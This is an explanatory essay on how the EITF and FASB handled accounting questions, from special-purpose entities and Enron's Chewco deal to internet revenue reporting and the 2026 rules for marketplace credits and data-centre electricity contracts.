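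FASB removed the category of extraordinary items on 9 January 2015, through ASU 2015-01. Its staff had found only 30 such items in the previous five years, while companies and auditors still had to spend time deciding whether events qualified. The change took effect for annual periods beginning after 15 December 2015, according to Tian and Crowley in *Heads Up — FASB issues ASU on extraordinary items*. Companies must still disclose unusual or infrequent events, on a line within ordinary results or in the notes. IFRS Accounting Standards also prohibit extraordinary items.

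One of FASB's reasons for the change was that an event might be extraordinary in one industry and not in another, which was the difficulty the task force had met with insurers. The board had in effect extended the 2001 answer to every event. This gives the task force's judgement only limited support, because the board also noted that practice had interpreted the category narrowly, and the 2001 decision had helped to narrow it. When the board began discussing the change in May 2014, its members cited the attacks as an event that had never qualified as extraordinary, although the task force had ruled out the treatment without finding that the attacks failed the test.

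## Special-purpose entities and energy trading before Enron's collapse

About ten years before its answer on the attacks of 2001, the EITF wrote one for a particular kind of lease. By the late 1990s, companies were applying that answer to deals that had nothing to do with leasing. The energy trader Enron used such deals to keep hundreds of millions of dollars of debt out of its accounts before it went bankrupt in December 2001. A second EITF answer required energy traders to report profits on long contracts immediately, even when they had to estimate the contracts' value themselves.

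### Debt that a company does not report

A special-purpose entity (SPE) is a company, partnership or trust set up for a narrow purpose, often to own particular assets and borrow against them. Many have ordinary uses. For example, a bank can sell mortgages to an SPE, and investors may lend to the SPE at a lower interest rate than they would charge the bank because they take on only the risk of those mortgages. The accounting question is whether the business behind the SPE, called its sponsor, must consolidate it, which means adding all the SPE's assets and debts to the sponsor's own balance sheet.

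Suppose a company has $200 million of debt and $200 million of equity (its owners' stake), and wants a $100 million power plant. If it borrows the full price, its debt rises to $300 million, or 1.5 times its equity. Instead, it sets up an SPE. An outside investor puts in $3 million, a bank lends $97 million, and the entity buys the plant and leases it to the company. If the company does not have to consolidate the entity, it still reports $200 million of debt, equal to its equity.

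Enron cared a great deal about such ratios. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), a board committee's report on Enron's dealings with entities run by its own employees, explained that the company's trading business depended on a good credit rating. Enron's managers preferred to keep entities off the balance sheet because this made the company look less indebted to analysts and rating agencies. Enron could also record gains on transactions with an unconsolidated entity, as if it were an unrelated company.

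### From a lease question to a 3% test

The base standard, from 1959, presumed that a company should consolidate any business in which it had a "controlling financial interest", which usually meant most of the voting shares. Voting shares are a poor guide to who controls an SPE, because it may have very little equity and its contracts may settle most decisions in advance. Davis writes in *When to consolidate a special purpose entity* that FASB had never defined the term and had only given examples.

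In 1990 the task force took up Issue 90-15, which concerned leases in which the property's owner was little more than a shell. The company using the property could leave such an entity out of its accounts only if an independent owner had made a substantive investment and kept it at risk throughout the deal. The SEC's staff held that this investment had to be at least 3% of the entity's total capital, but, as Powers and his colleagues noted, the staff also said that the right level depended on the entity's circumstances.

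Companies soon used SPEs in other deals to get the same accounting result, and the task force issued further guidance because practice varied. At the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Are Current Financial Accounting Standards Protecting Investors?* (2002), a hearing held ten weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, FASB's chairman, Edmund Jenkins, described the rules for all SPEs. He cited Issue 90-15 and its 1996 follow-up, both about leases, and a short EITF topic on SPEs. Outside owners needed a substantive investment, "generally meaning at least 3 percent", as well as control of the entity and a real share of its risks and rewards. The SEC's staff had offered 3% as a minimum, but in practice it had become sufficient.

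In the power plant example, 3% of $100 million is $3 million. If the investor puts in only $2.9 million and the bank lends $97.1 million, the company must report the whole plant and the whole loan. If the investor puts in another $100,000 and has control, the company reports neither.

The extra $100,000 hardly changes who bears the risk. Suppose the company has guaranteed the bank's loan and the plant loses $20 million in value. The investor loses $3 million and the company must cover the other $17 million, or 85% of the loss. The company had to disclose such guarantees in the notes to its accounts, where a careful reader could find them, but the loan was missing from the totals that most people used.

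### Chewco

From 1993 Enron shared control of a $500 million investment partnership, JEDI, with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Enron did not consolidate JEDI because neither partner controlled it alone. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to move its money into a larger partnership, and agreed to a price of $383 million for CalPERS's stake in JEDI. Enron then needed a new partner to keep JEDI's debt off its own balance sheet.

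The new partner was Chewco, named after the *Star Wars* character Chewbacca and run by Michael Kopper, an employee in Enron's finance department. According to Powers and colleagues, Enron and Kopper looked for outside investors and found none, so they put together the following financing.

| Source of Chewco's money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loan from Barclays Bank, with Enron's guarantee | $240 million |
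| Advance from JEDI | $132 million |
| Money that Enron treated as outside equity | $11.5 million |
| Total | $383.5 million |

Three per cent of $383.5 million is about $11.5 million. Kopper supplied about $125,000 of the equity. Barclays lent the other $11.4 million to two shell companies behind Chewco, under documents that required them to pay "yield" instead of interest. This wording let the bank treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. The investigators said this was not unusual in SPE financing at the time.

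Barclays also wanted security, so JEDI paid $6.6 million in cash into reserve accounts that the bank could draw on. The bank could not lose money it already held as collateral, so even if the loans counted as equity, only $4.9 million was at risk, or 1.3% of the total. If they counted as loans, Chewco had no outside equity at all, because Kopper worked for Enron.

In November 2001 Enron retroactively consolidated Chewco and JEDI because Chewco's equity had been $6.6 million short of the amount needed to keep them off Enron's balance sheet. The consolidation added $711 million, more than a hundred times the shortfall, to the debt Enron had reported for 1997. It also cut Enron's net income for 1997 to 2000 by $405 million, about 15% of the original total.

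### Building deals to fit a number

The people who put Chewco together aimed to meet the 3% equity threshold. An early version of the terms barred Barclays from using the reserve accounts if that would take Chewco's equity below it. Ben Glisan, who was responsible for Enron's accounting for the deal, followed the guidance on outside equity closely. A handwritten note, apparently his, lists "minimization of 3rd party capital" among the deal's unique characteristics. He declined to discuss the note with the investigators, so his meaning is uncertain, but the phrase fits the financing well.

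Other companies could buy structures of this kind ready-made. Robert Herdman, the SEC's chief accountant, told the House hearing that investment banks were obtaining opinions from accountants on whether hypothetical transactions complied with the standards. The banks could then design products around the detailed rules to produce a particular result in a client's accounts. The day before the hearing, Herdman had written to the profession's auditing board to ask it to ban such opinions. Before it has a client, a bank can check a structure against a 3% threshold more easily than it can judge whether an investment will be "substantive".

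The 3% figure probably displaced auditors' judgement because it was easier to defend. An auditor who thought that a risky entity needed 10% of outside equity had to justify a figure that wasn't in the guidance to a client who could point to one that was. Once auditors accepted 3% for leases, a client with another kind of SPE could ask why its entity needed more, and the auditor had no separate standard to cite. Herdman listed "demands for a single answer to every question" among the reasons accounting standards had become so detailed. The SEC's staff had warned that the amount needed could depend on the circumstances, but a company could apply 3% to a new kind of deal and ignore the warning.

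### Whether the test caused the failure

FASB argued in its defence that Enron had broken the rules. Jenkins quoted Lynn Turner, Herdman's predecessor, who had told the Senate that new accounting rules "were not needed to prevent the restatements". The Chewco case supports this argument. Even this lenient test had some value, because Enron could not find one independent investor willing to put $11.4 million into a $383 million deal. If Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had applied the test properly, Enron would have reported the debt from 1997. Andersen's chief executive testified that the firm had not known about the cash collateral.

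That defence does little to show that the test was a good one. If an outsider had put another $6.6 million at risk, Chewco could have met the equity requirement, and Enron might have kept the same debt off its balance sheet with almost the same exposure to loss. At a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing, one speaker said that in one case Enron had failed the 3% test only through "a technical violation", and that most companies used SPEs for legitimate purposes.

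Enron's largest misstatements had more to do with hedges that it had mostly funded itself. It set up four SPEs, called the Raptors, which promised to cover its losses on various investments. They accounted for $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. Their outside equity came from a partnership run by Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow. But the investigators objected mainly that Enron had provided most of the capital the Raptors would use to pay it, largely in its own shares, so it had never passed the risk to anyone else. Raising the outside-equity threshold to 5% or 6% would not have solved this.

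FASB bears some responsibility too, because the task force was filling a gap it had left. FASB began work on consolidation in 1982, though Jenkins told CFO magazine's Ronald Fink that SPEs were not on the agenda at first. It published drafts in 1995 and 1999 that would have dealt with them. Companies and accountants objected, sometimes because the drafts gave too little detail and sometimes because companies would have had to consolidate entities they wanted to leave out. FASB suspended the draft in January 2001. The fiercest argument was over whether a company could control another without owning a majority of it, a question that affected far more than SPEs. Herdman told the House committee that the task force and the SEC's staff had tried to address some of these issues, but "without an underlying principle the result has been disappointing".

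The 3% test gave companies an accepted way to keep thinly funded entities off their balance sheets, though it did not make Enron misreport Chewco. It probably also made the missing standard seem less urgent, since auditors had an answer they could use. Ten days after Enron filed for bankruptcy, Herdman still told Congress that SPE accounting was "working as well as could be expected", although he wanted FASB to finish its project. How much the accounting contributed to the bankruptcy is harder to judge. The board's investigators did not examine its causes, but they concluded that the restatement and related announcements had destroyed the market's confidence in Enron.

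### Interpretation 46

FASB moved much faster once it separated SPEs from the wider argument about control. On 13 February 2002 it decided to go ahead with a staff proposal. Deloitte (2002) described the resulting draft as "fast track", with comments due by 30 August, and the board heard from critics at a public roundtable a month later. It issued Interpretation 46 in January 2003, eleven months after the February decision. By then, an answer about leases had stood in for a standard for about twelve years. Under the 1990 rules, that answer had not needed a board vote.

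Under Interpretation 46, a company first considers whether an entity has enough equity at risk to finance its activities without further support. An entity that does not is generally a "variable interest entity", and the party that would absorb most of its expected losses or receive most of its expected gains must consolidate it, regardless of who holds the votes. In the power plant example, the bank lent $97 million only because the company guaranteed the loan, so the investor's $3 million was not enough. The company would bear $17 million of a $20 million loss, so it would have to report the plant and the debt.

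The new test was closer to the economics of these deals, but designers could structure deals around it too. projectfinance.law's *New Rules For Off-Balance-Sheet Financing* pointed out that if nobody has a majority of either the losses or the gains, nobody consolidates the entity. This gave sponsors a reason to divide the risks among several parties. According to projectfinance.law's *SEC Takes Aim at Lease Accounting*, the SEC's staff later wanted FASB to improve or redo the interpretation because companies had found it too easy to avoid. By the time of FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009), companies also had to consider whether the investors at risk had the power to direct the activities that most affected the entity's performance, a question that takes more judgement and that designers cannot settle by adjusting a percentage.

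### Energy contracts without market prices

The task force's other answer dealt with profits. An energy trader may agree to buy or sell electricity for many years, and often pays nothing to sign. Jenkins explained that under cost-based accounting, such a contract might not appear in the accounts until the trader settled or transferred it, even if a sharp move in prices had left the trader facing a large loss. Financial traders had long avoided this problem by marking their contracts to market, which means revaluing them at current prices and reporting the change in value as profit or loss.

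In Issue 98-10, the EITF (1998) required the same treatment for energy trading contracts. Companies had to use quoted prices from active markets where these existed, and otherwise "the best information available in the circumstances", including valuation models. The rule applied only to trading operations, and the task force listed 31 indicators for recognising one, such as whether the staff were known as traders. But the rule covered some contracts that were not derivatives under the standard FASB had issued that June, so the energy industry had a rule of its own.

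Suppose a trader agrees to buy 1 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year for 20 years, at $30 each. Market quotes exist for the first three years, also at $30, but the trader has to assume a price for the other 17. The contract is worth nothing if it assumes $30, but $34 million if it assumes $32, or about $14 million after discounting at 8% a year. The trader reports that $14 million as profit on the day it signs, before it has received any electricity. An auditor can check the model's arithmetic but has no market price for year 15 to compare with the assumption. Managers whose pay depends on this year's profit have a reason to prefer $32.

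According to CFO (2005), Enron raised its earnings by booking gains at the start of contracts that it valued with its own models. Enron had already been marking gas contracts to market since 1992, with the agreement of the SEC's staff, when the task force made the method mandatory for energy trading generally in Issue 98-10. The task force did not require any market evidence for the later years of a contract.

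Herdman told Congress in December 2001 that he knew of no evidence that mark-to-market accounting had misled investors. *A Note on Value Relevance of Mark-to-market Values of Energy Contracts* later compared the values companies reported under Issue 98-10 with the market value of their shares. The energy contracts' gains over their original value were not relevant to valuing the companies. Investors may therefore have given these gains little weight, though the result cannot show whether any company inflated them on purpose.

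### The withdrawal of Issue 98-10

The task force withdrew the answer in stages through Issue 02-3. In June 2002 it required traders to report gains and losses on energy trading net. A trader that bought gas for $99 million and sold it for $100 million would report a $1 million gain instead of $100 million of revenue. The task force had tentatively reached the same conclusion in 1998 and then dropped it.

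On 25 October 2002 it rescinded Issue 98-10, less than four years after adopting it. Companies could then mark energy trading contracts to market only if they were derivatives, as Energy Risk's *A mark-to-market u-turn* reported. Even for derivatives, Issue 02-3 barred a gain at signing unless quoted prices or other observable market data supported it. The trader in the example could no longer report $14 million based on its own forecast.

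This answer also came to cover more than the facts it was written for, even though it set no numerical threshold. In ThinkAdvisor (2003), the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, complained that FASB's staff had extended Issue 02-3 from energy trading to all derivatives "solely through the October meeting minutes process". An accounting executive at a large US bank told CFO that companies had generally stopped booking up-front gains on interest-rate swaps and other contracts that they valued with internal models. He complained that the guidance barred them from recording the gain at signing but gave no method for recording it afterwards. FASB was by then writing a general standard on measuring fair value, and in June 2005 it decided to nullify the restriction.

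## Internet company revenue: from quick answers to a single standard

While energy traders were estimating profits on long contracts, internet companies raised the question of how much of a customer's payment to count as revenue. Suppose a website sells a hotel room for $200 and pays the hotel $180. If the website is the seller, it reports $200 of revenue and $180 of costs, which accountants call gross reporting. If it is only the hotel's agent, it reports its $20 commission as revenue, which is net reporting. It earns $20 before its own running costs either way, but gross reporting makes its revenue ten times larger.

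The difference mattered in 1999 because investors were valuing internet companies on their revenue. *Determinants of Revenue Reporting Practices for Internet Firms* (Bowen, Davis and Rajgopal, 2002) explains that most of these companies made losses, so analysts could not compare share prices with earnings and used sales instead. If the website sells 100,000 rooms a year and investors pay ten times revenue, it is worth $200 million under gross reporting and $20 million under net. Priceline, which sold airline tickets and hotel rooms online, reported $152 million of revenue for one quarter but had $18 million left after paying the airlines and hotels.

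A careful reader could find the $18 million, because Priceline reported it as gross profit. Still, Bowen and colleagues found that each extra dollar of quarterly revenue was associated with about $70 more in market value, after controlling for earnings, net assets and size. They did not separate inflated revenue from other revenue, so their result cannot show that gross reporting misled anyone. But managers had a reason to try it, and the companies using up their cash fastest were more likely to choose accounting methods that raised reported revenue.

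### The SEC's list

On 18 October 1999 the SEC's chief accountant sent FASB a list of 20 questions about internet companies, mostly for the EITF (Turner, 1999, *Letter From the Chief Accountant*). Turner gave the question of whether to report revenue gross or net the highest of three priority levels. Other questions concerned websites that swapped advertisements and both recorded revenue, and internet providers that gave $400 off a new computer to anyone who signed up for three years. Some providers wanted to call the $400 a marketing cost so that it would not reduce their revenue. Turner generally held that an internet company should follow the same accounting as a traditional company making a similar deal.

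The SEC's staff answered some questions themselves. In the December speech *Current Accounting Projects*, Taub (1999) discussed websites that charged for a period of access and reported the whole fee as revenue as soon as they had set up the customer's password. The companies argued that keeping the site running cost them almost nothing. Taub replied that the customer was paying for access over time, so the company had to spread the revenue over that period.

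The EITF worked quickly too. FASB published its answer on advertising swaps in January 2000, three months after the letter. By June 2001 the task force had reached a consensus on 10 of the 16 items listed in a Journal of Accountancy table, though it had only partly settled one of the 10.

### Gross or net: Issue 99-19

FASB published the answer on gross and net reporting, Issue 99-19, in July 2000. It gave companies 11 indicators to weigh. *Guidance on identifying agency arrangements*, a 2007 IASB staff paper, reproduced many of them.

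| Fact about the sale | Points to | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The company is responsible to the customer for the product or service | Gross | Strong |
| The company bears the risk of unsold or returned stock | Gross | Strong |
| The company can set the price | Gross | Ordinary |
| The company changes the product or performs part of the service | Gross | Ordinary |
| The company chooses the supplier | Gross | Ordinary |
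| The company helps decide the specifications | Gross | Ordinary |
| The company bears the risk of loss or damage after the order or in transit | Gross | Weaker |
| The company loses money if the customer does not pay | Gross | Weaker |
| The supplier is responsible to the customer | Net | Strong |
| The company earns a fixed fee or percentage | Net | Ordinary |
| The supplier loses money if the customer does not pay | Net | Ordinary |

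In one of the task force's examples, a business commits to buying a set number of airline tickets and must pay for them even if it cannot resell them. The business reports gross because it sets its own prices and bears the loss on unsold tickets, although the fact that only the airline can fly the passenger points to net reporting.

Other travel sellers were harder to classify. Travel Weekly's *Merchant model lifts Expedia revenues* describes how Expedia resold travel at a markup but could return to the supplier anything not reserved a week in advance. Expedia's control over the markup pointed to gross reporting, but its lack of inventory risk pointed to net, and Issue 99-19 had no formula for combining the two.

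Issue 99-19 avoided the mistake of the 3% test for special-purpose entities, which had given deal designers a number to aim at. Its weakness was that it stated no principle behind the indicators. Muir and Mazzella (2015), in *Gross Versus Net Revenue Reporting*, a memo by FASB's staff, reported that some companies counted the indicators for gross and for net reporting, while others looked for the example closest to their own business. The examples had not changed since 2000, so they helped little with newer online services. Fifteen years after Issue 99-19, whether to report revenue gross or net was still among the questions that companies most often took to regulators and to their auditors' head offices.

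### Bundled sales: Issue 00-21

Issue 00-21 concerned companies that sell several things for one price, such as a machine and its installation. These companies have to decide whether to account for the parts separately and, if so, how much of the price to assign to each.

In July 2001, after the EITF had worked on the problem for more than a year, Turner, the SEC's chief accountant, told FASB that the problem had "outgrown" the task force. The EITF had to decide what counts as delivery and what counts as a separate source of revenue, and these questions affected almost every company. Construction and software already had their own rules for bundles, so a consensus would add another set. Turner said his staff would object to any consensus until there was a full standard on revenue, and he asked the IASB to write one with FASB and other national boards. FASB and the IASB soon took up the project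 that produced the 2014 standard.

Companies still needed an answer in the meantime, and the task force reached a consensus in 2003 after all. That December the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 104* (2003) referred companies to it. A company had to separate a delivered item if three conditions held:

- The item had value to the customer on its own.
- The company had reliable evidence of the fair value of whatever it had not yet delivered.
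- If the customer could return the item, delivery of the rest was probable and within the company's control.

The company then divided the price in proportion to fair values, but it could not allocate to a delivered item any money that depended on delivering something else. Suppose a machine worth $90,000 costs the seller $75,000, and its installation, worth $10,000, costs $6,000. The customer pays $70,000 on delivery and $30,000 after installation. Dividing the price by fair value would allocate $90,000 to the machine, but this limit reduces that to $70,000. The seller therefore reports a $5,000 loss on delivery and a $24,000 profit on installation, although both parts of the deal are profitable at fair value.

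Hodge, a member of the SEC's staff, discussed losses of this kind in a speech, *2003 Thirty-First AICPA National Conference on Current SEC Developments* (2003). Companies had asked whether they could avoid these losses by not separating the items, and the staff said no. In some cases the staff let a company record the loss as an investment in the rest of the contract. The task force had chosen not to address how to account for costs because the subject was too broad, so companies were, in Hodge's words, "on their own to a great extent".

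The fair-value condition also caused problems. A company with no evidence of what the undelivered part was worth generally had to treat the whole bundle as one item and spread the revenue, as The Tax Adviser explains. The task force eventually replaced the answer with Issue 08-1, which dropped this condition and let companies divide the price using their own estimates of selling prices.

### Payments to customers: Issue 01-9

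Issue 01-9 brought together several answers about payments from a seller to its customers. The task force presumed that such a payment is a discount, which reduces revenue. A company could treat it as a cost only if it received an "identifiable benefit" in return and could estimate the benefit's value. The benefit had to be something the company could have bought from someone who did not buy its products.

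For example, a cereal maker sells $100 of cereal to a supermarket and pays the supermarket $10. If the $10 is for stocking the cereal, the cereal maker reports $90 of revenue. If the $10 buys an advertisement worth $10 in the supermarket's magazine, the cereal maker reports $100 of revenue and $10 of advertising costs. If the advertisement is worth only $6, the other $4 is a discount and revenue is $96. Unlike Issue 99-19, this answer included a principle that accountants could apply to new kinds of payment.

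### Similar sales, different revenue

By the 2000s, US companies had more than 200 revenue rules for particular industries and transactions, according to Armanino's *Long-awaited FASB, IASB guidance significantly changes revenue recognition in financial statements*. An SEC staff bulletin listed separate rules for franchises, recorded music, cable television, property sales, construction and software, as well as several EITF issues.

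Suppose two companies each sell a device with two years of support for $1,000 on the first day of the year. Neither has ever sold support separately, but a competitor charges $200 for it. The first company follows Issue 00-21, which allows a competitor's price as evidence of the support's value. It reports $800 in revenue for the device immediately and $100 a year for support. The second company's device falls under the software rules, which allow only the company's own prices as evidence, so it must spread the full $1,000 over two years. In the first year, the first company reports $900 in revenue and the second reports $500.

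This patchwork began with the industry rules, which came before the quick answers. But each quick answer applied only to sales that no other rule covered, so companies had to argue about which rule covered a sale. Hodge described contracts that combined custom software with years of computer services. Companies had usually accounted for these contracts entirely under the construction rules, and some thought the task force could not override those rules because they ranked higher. The SEC's staff decided that companies had to use the conditions in Issue 00-21 to determine whether to account for the software and the services separately.

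### One model based on control

The standard that FASB and the IASB issued in May 2014, known in the Codification as Topic 606, replaced nearly all of these rules. PBMares lists the standard's five steps. A company identifies its contract with a customer and the separate promises in it, works out the total price, divides that price among the promises, and reports revenue as it fulfils each one. A company fulfils a promise when the customer gains control of the good or service, meaning the ability to direct its use and obtain substantially all its remaining benefits. If both companies in the example estimate that support would sell for $200 and the device for $800, they now report $900 each in the first year.

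Whether a company reports revenue gross or net also depends on control. Deloitte's *Revenue Recognition* explains that a company reports gross if it controls the good or service before the customer receives it, and net if it only arranges for someone else to provide it. For example, a website that commits to paying for 100 hotel rooms before it has found guests has a good case for reporting gross, while one that passes bookings to the hotel for a commission reports net.

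Topic 606 kept much of the task force's work, including five of the Issue 99-19 indicators as evidence of whether a company is an agent. It divides the price among the items sold in proportion to their selling prices, as Issue 08-1 did, but drops the cap in Issue 00-21. A payment to a customer still reduces revenue unless the company receives a "distinct" good or service in return. The boards compared this test with the earlier "identifiable benefit" test in their explanation of the standard, which Better Regulation reproduces.

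The survival of the task force's indicators is only weak evidence that they were a good idea. Muir and Mazzella wrote that the boards last formally discussed gross and net reporting in June 2009 and never set out to overhaul it. An IASB staff paper for that discussion described the issue as mainly one of presentation. The boards had therefore put a new principle, control, above indicators that the task force had written for a different purpose, to show who bore the risks and rewards of a sale. Accountants soon asked whether to consider control first or use the indicators to judge it.

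### The Transition Resource Group

FASB and the IASB expected questions, so they set up a joint Transition Resource Group with members from companies, audit firms and investors. Its first agenda paper, *Gross versus Net Revenue* (IFRS Foundation and FASB, 2014), prepared for a July 2014 meeting, gives the example of a game publisher that sells virtual goods through an app store. The publisher must deliver the goods, but the store sets the price and bears the risk that a player does not pay. If a player pays $10 for a virtual sword and the store keeps $3, the publisher might report revenue of $10 (gross) or $7 (net). In some of these arrangements, the publisher did not know what the player had paid.

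The group could not issue rules. Its members discussed each question in public, and FASB then used the discussion to decide whether people could understand and apply the standard as written. If they could, the staff's memos and the minutes were the only explanation. If not, FASB amended the Codification, as it did for gross and net reporting in 2016, before most companies had to use the standard. That amendment clarified how the indicators relate to control, and there are now three of them: responsibility for fulfilling the promise, inventory risk and discretion over price.

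The group discussed more than 100 questions in eight meetings between July 2014 and November 2016, and FASB's staff recorded the questions in 60 memos. These figures come from Larry Smith, the former EITF chairman, who criticised the arrangement in Bloomberg Tax in October 2019, two years after leaving FASB's board.

Smith's main objection was that nobody knew what authority the memos had. He asked whether the SEC would make a company correct its accounts for ignoring one, and how an accountant who read only the Codification would learn that the memos existed. He had similar doubts about the questions and answers that FASB's staff were publishing on other standards, because the board had not sought public comment on them. He thought some of them only repeated the Codification in different words. If the SEC treated such material as binding, the US could return to the several levels of GAAP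 that the Codification had replaced. Smith wanted any useful answer to go into the Codification through normal due process.

He acknowledged that many companies and auditors disagreed and were pressing FASB for more informal answers. They had good reasons. The group got through its questions in 28 months, while a single amendment on preferred dividends later took 13 months. Most of the answers also came before companies had published any results under the new standard, when changing methods was easy. And an informal explanation is easier to correct than a rule. FASB's staff later compiled the memos into a set of implementation questions and answers, which made them easier to find. This did not settle how binding they were, but auditors rely on them heavily. Deloitte's *Consideration Payable to a Customer*, part of the firm's guide to the standard, cites them alongside the Codification.

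### Payments to a customer's customers

One of those informal answers has now returned to the EITF. Suppose an online marketplace charges merchants 10% of each sale. A shopper buys a $100 jacket and uses a $5 credit from the marketplace, which pays the merchant as if the shopper had paid in full. The marketplace collects a $10 fee and spends $5 on the credit. If the credit is a discount to the merchant, who is the marketplace's customer, revenue is $5. If it is advertising aimed at shoppers, revenue is $10 and the marketplace has a $5 marketing cost, but the profit is the same, as with the hotel room in 1999.

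The staff's memos and a 2021 speech by a member of the SEC's staff had already addressed this. Deloitte's guide based the answer on what the merchant could expect. If the marketplace regularly advertises its credits, merchants know about them and have reason to count on them, so the credits reduce revenue. If it occasionally emails a credit to a few shoppers and merchants never learn of it, the marketplace may be able to treat the credit as marketing.

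Companies still accounted for such payments in different ways. The EITF took up the question in March 2026, and on 23 June it considered three answers, according to Deloitte's *Summary of the June Meeting of the Emerging Issues Task Force* (2026). The broadest would have treated every payment to a customer's customer as a payment to the customer. Another would have covered payments that the company had explicitly promised or that mainly benefited the customer. The task force unanimously chose the third, under which a payment counts if the company has promised it to the customer, even implicitly, or if it is in substance a price cut that the customer reasonably expects. This answer is very close to what the SEC's staff member had said in 2021.

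FASB agreed with the task force on 19 August (Deloitte, *FASB Holds August 19 Meeting*, 2026) and had issued a proposal by 22 October (Bramwell, *FASB Aims to Clarify Revenue Accounting for Consideration Payable to a Customer*, 2026). The episode supports Smith in one respect, because years of informal guidance had not produced uniform accounting. But that guidance also gave the task force an answer that auditors had already tried on real contracts, which probably made a unanimous vote easier.

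The proposed rule will itself need interpreting. A marketplace that doesn't tell merchants about its credits may be able to report more revenue than one that does, even if both spend the same amount. The broadest option would have removed the incentive to hide credits, but it would also have treated genuine advertising as a discount. The task force asked for examples of an "implied promise" and a "reasonable expectation", and FASB agreed to add examples to the Codification. If the history of Issue 99-19 is any guide, companies will look for the example that most resembles their own business, and FASB will have to keep the examples up to date.

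## Electricity contracts for data centres, 2025 to 2026

At the June 2026 meeting where it voted on marketplace credits, the EITF also discussed a newer kind of electricity contract. Technology companies need so much electricity for their data centres that some now agree to buy it for up to 20 years. Deloitte calls these contracts retail power purchase agreements because the buyer uses the power itself. Many commit the buyer to a minimum volume so that the supplier can recover what it spends on infrastructure. Under US rules such a contract often counts as a derivative, so the buyer may have to account for it much as a bank accounts for a swap.

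### Why a power contract can count as a derivative

The Codification defines a derivative broadly, as a contract that costs little or nothing to sign and whose value depends on a price or similar variable applied to a set quantity. The parties must also be able to settle it net, by paying the difference between the contract price and the market price instead of exchanging the goods. A contract for physical delivery also meets this last condition if the buyer can easily turn the goods into cash, which is often true of electricity because it trades on active wholesale markets. A company must report a derivative at fair value and include each change in that value in profit.

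Suppose a company agrees to buy 1 million megawatt-hours a year for 20 years at $60 each, enough for a data centre that draws about 114 megawatts around the clock. The market price then falls to $55, and the company assumes it will stay there. The company is now paying $5 million a year more than it would under a new contract. Discounted at 8% a year, the difference comes to about $49 million, which the company reports as a loss for the quarter, even though its planned payments and electricity use haven't changed. Market quotes rarely extend 20 years ahead, so most of the $49 million depends on the company's own forecast of prices. Energy traders in the 1990s relied on their own forecasts in the same way.

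The "normal purchases and normal sales" exception is meant to exempt ordinary supply contracts from this treatment. According to Accounting Today's *FASB Updates Accounting Standards for Electricity Contracts*, it covers purchases and sales of non-financial goods in quantities that a company expects to use or sell over a reasonable period. A company that qualifies records the electricity as a cost on receipt and does not record the market value of the contract's remaining years.

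### Why uncertain demand is a problem

According to PwC, the exception applies only if physical delivery is probable when the parties sign the contract and remains probable until the contract ends. Deloitte lists three features of the new contracts that make this hard to show: regulators may have to approve the project, construction may run late, and nobody knows how much power the buyer will need in later years.

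If the data centre opens a year late, its owner can't store the unused electricity, so the supplier will probably sell it on the market and the two companies will settle the difference between the contract price and the market price. At a market price of $55, the buyer would pay $5 for each megawatt-hour it did not take. This is net settlement, even though the buyer never meant to speculate on power prices.

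Demand forecasts have already proved unreliable. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) describes a plan to procure extra power in the region run by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. The original target was 6,800 megawatts, but after utilities lowered their forecasts of demand from very large customers, analysts at Jefferies thought it could be as low as 630 megawatts. A backstop fills a gap between supply and demand, so it can shrink much faster than demand does. Even so, the revision gives little reassurance to a finance director who has to describe 20 years of delivery as "probable".

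Terms that protect suppliers may make the accounting harder. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs for very large customers and other measures meant to weed out speculative projects. A minimum volume has a similar purpose, since a developer that has to pay for the power it reserves is less likely to reserve more than it needs. But a higher minimum also makes the buyer more likely to end up with a surplus, and so to fail the delivery condition.

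### From December to August

EY's *US Week in Review* (2025) listed the electricity question as a new EITF project in the week ending 18 December 2025. The task force discussed it at a closed education session in March 2026, deliberated on 23 June and recommended that FASB take it up. Deloitte's *FASB Holds August 5 Meeting* (2026) reports that the board added the project to its agenda on 5 August and made its main decisions at the same meeting.

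The task force had taken nearly eight months to reach a tentative answer after the question joined its agenda. The board still had to approve a draft by written ballot, publish it for comment, discuss the comments in public and issue a final ASU. On the question about marketplace credits, the board took about two months to publish a proposal after making its decision. A pension question moved more slowly. The task force voted on it on 9 September 2025, the board took it up in January 2026, according to Deloitte, and the comment period ran until 10 August 2026, according to Accounting Today's *FASB proposes guidance on market-return cash balance plans*.

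The preferred-stock rule took a year from the board's agenda to the final text. At that pace the board would issue the electricity rule in August 2027, well after companies with calendar financial years had published their 2026 accounts. The board would allow early adoption, but the rule would still come too late for those accounts.

The delay also affects how the accounts eventually change. FASB decided that companies would adopt the rule through a "cumulative-effect adjustment" to retained earnings, the profits a company has kept since it was founded. If the company in the example deducted its $49 million loss from profit in 2026 and adopted the rule in 2027, it would presumably add the $49 million back to retained earnings at the start of that year, without counting it in 2027 profit.

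### The alternatives

The simplest proposal was a new exception only for retail power purchase agreements. This would have left the delivery condition unchanged for other contracts, but FASB would have had to define the agreements tightly enough to exclude energy traders.

The task force could also have extended an existing exception for contracts that reserve generating capacity. FASB wrote that exception for companies that sell electricity and must keep enough capacity to serve their customers. A technology company has no such customers, so the reason for the exception would not easily apply to it.

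A third approach would have divided each contract in two. The company would treat the part it expected to settle net as a derivative and apply the normal purchases exception to the rest. If it expected to use 80% of the power, it would report the other 20% of the contract at fair value and recognise about $10 million of the $49 million loss. This approach seems to match the economics most closely, because a slightly larger surplus leads to a slightly larger derivative. But the company would have to keep estimating the split and explaining why it had changed.

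The task force preferred a threshold for physical delivery and sent FASB two versions. One required delivery of "substantially all" of the contracted power, meaning 90%, but allowed certain kinds of net settlement. The other required 70%. FASB chose the 70% threshold, for retail electricity contracts only.

With the lower figure, nobody needs to decide which net settlements are acceptable. Otherwise a company would have to show, for example, that it sold power back because of a construction delay and not because prices were high, and it might well have had both reasons. The drawback is that the lower figure allows more net settlement. On a contract for 20 million megawatt-hours, a buyer could settle 6 million net and still avoid measuring any of the contract at fair value.

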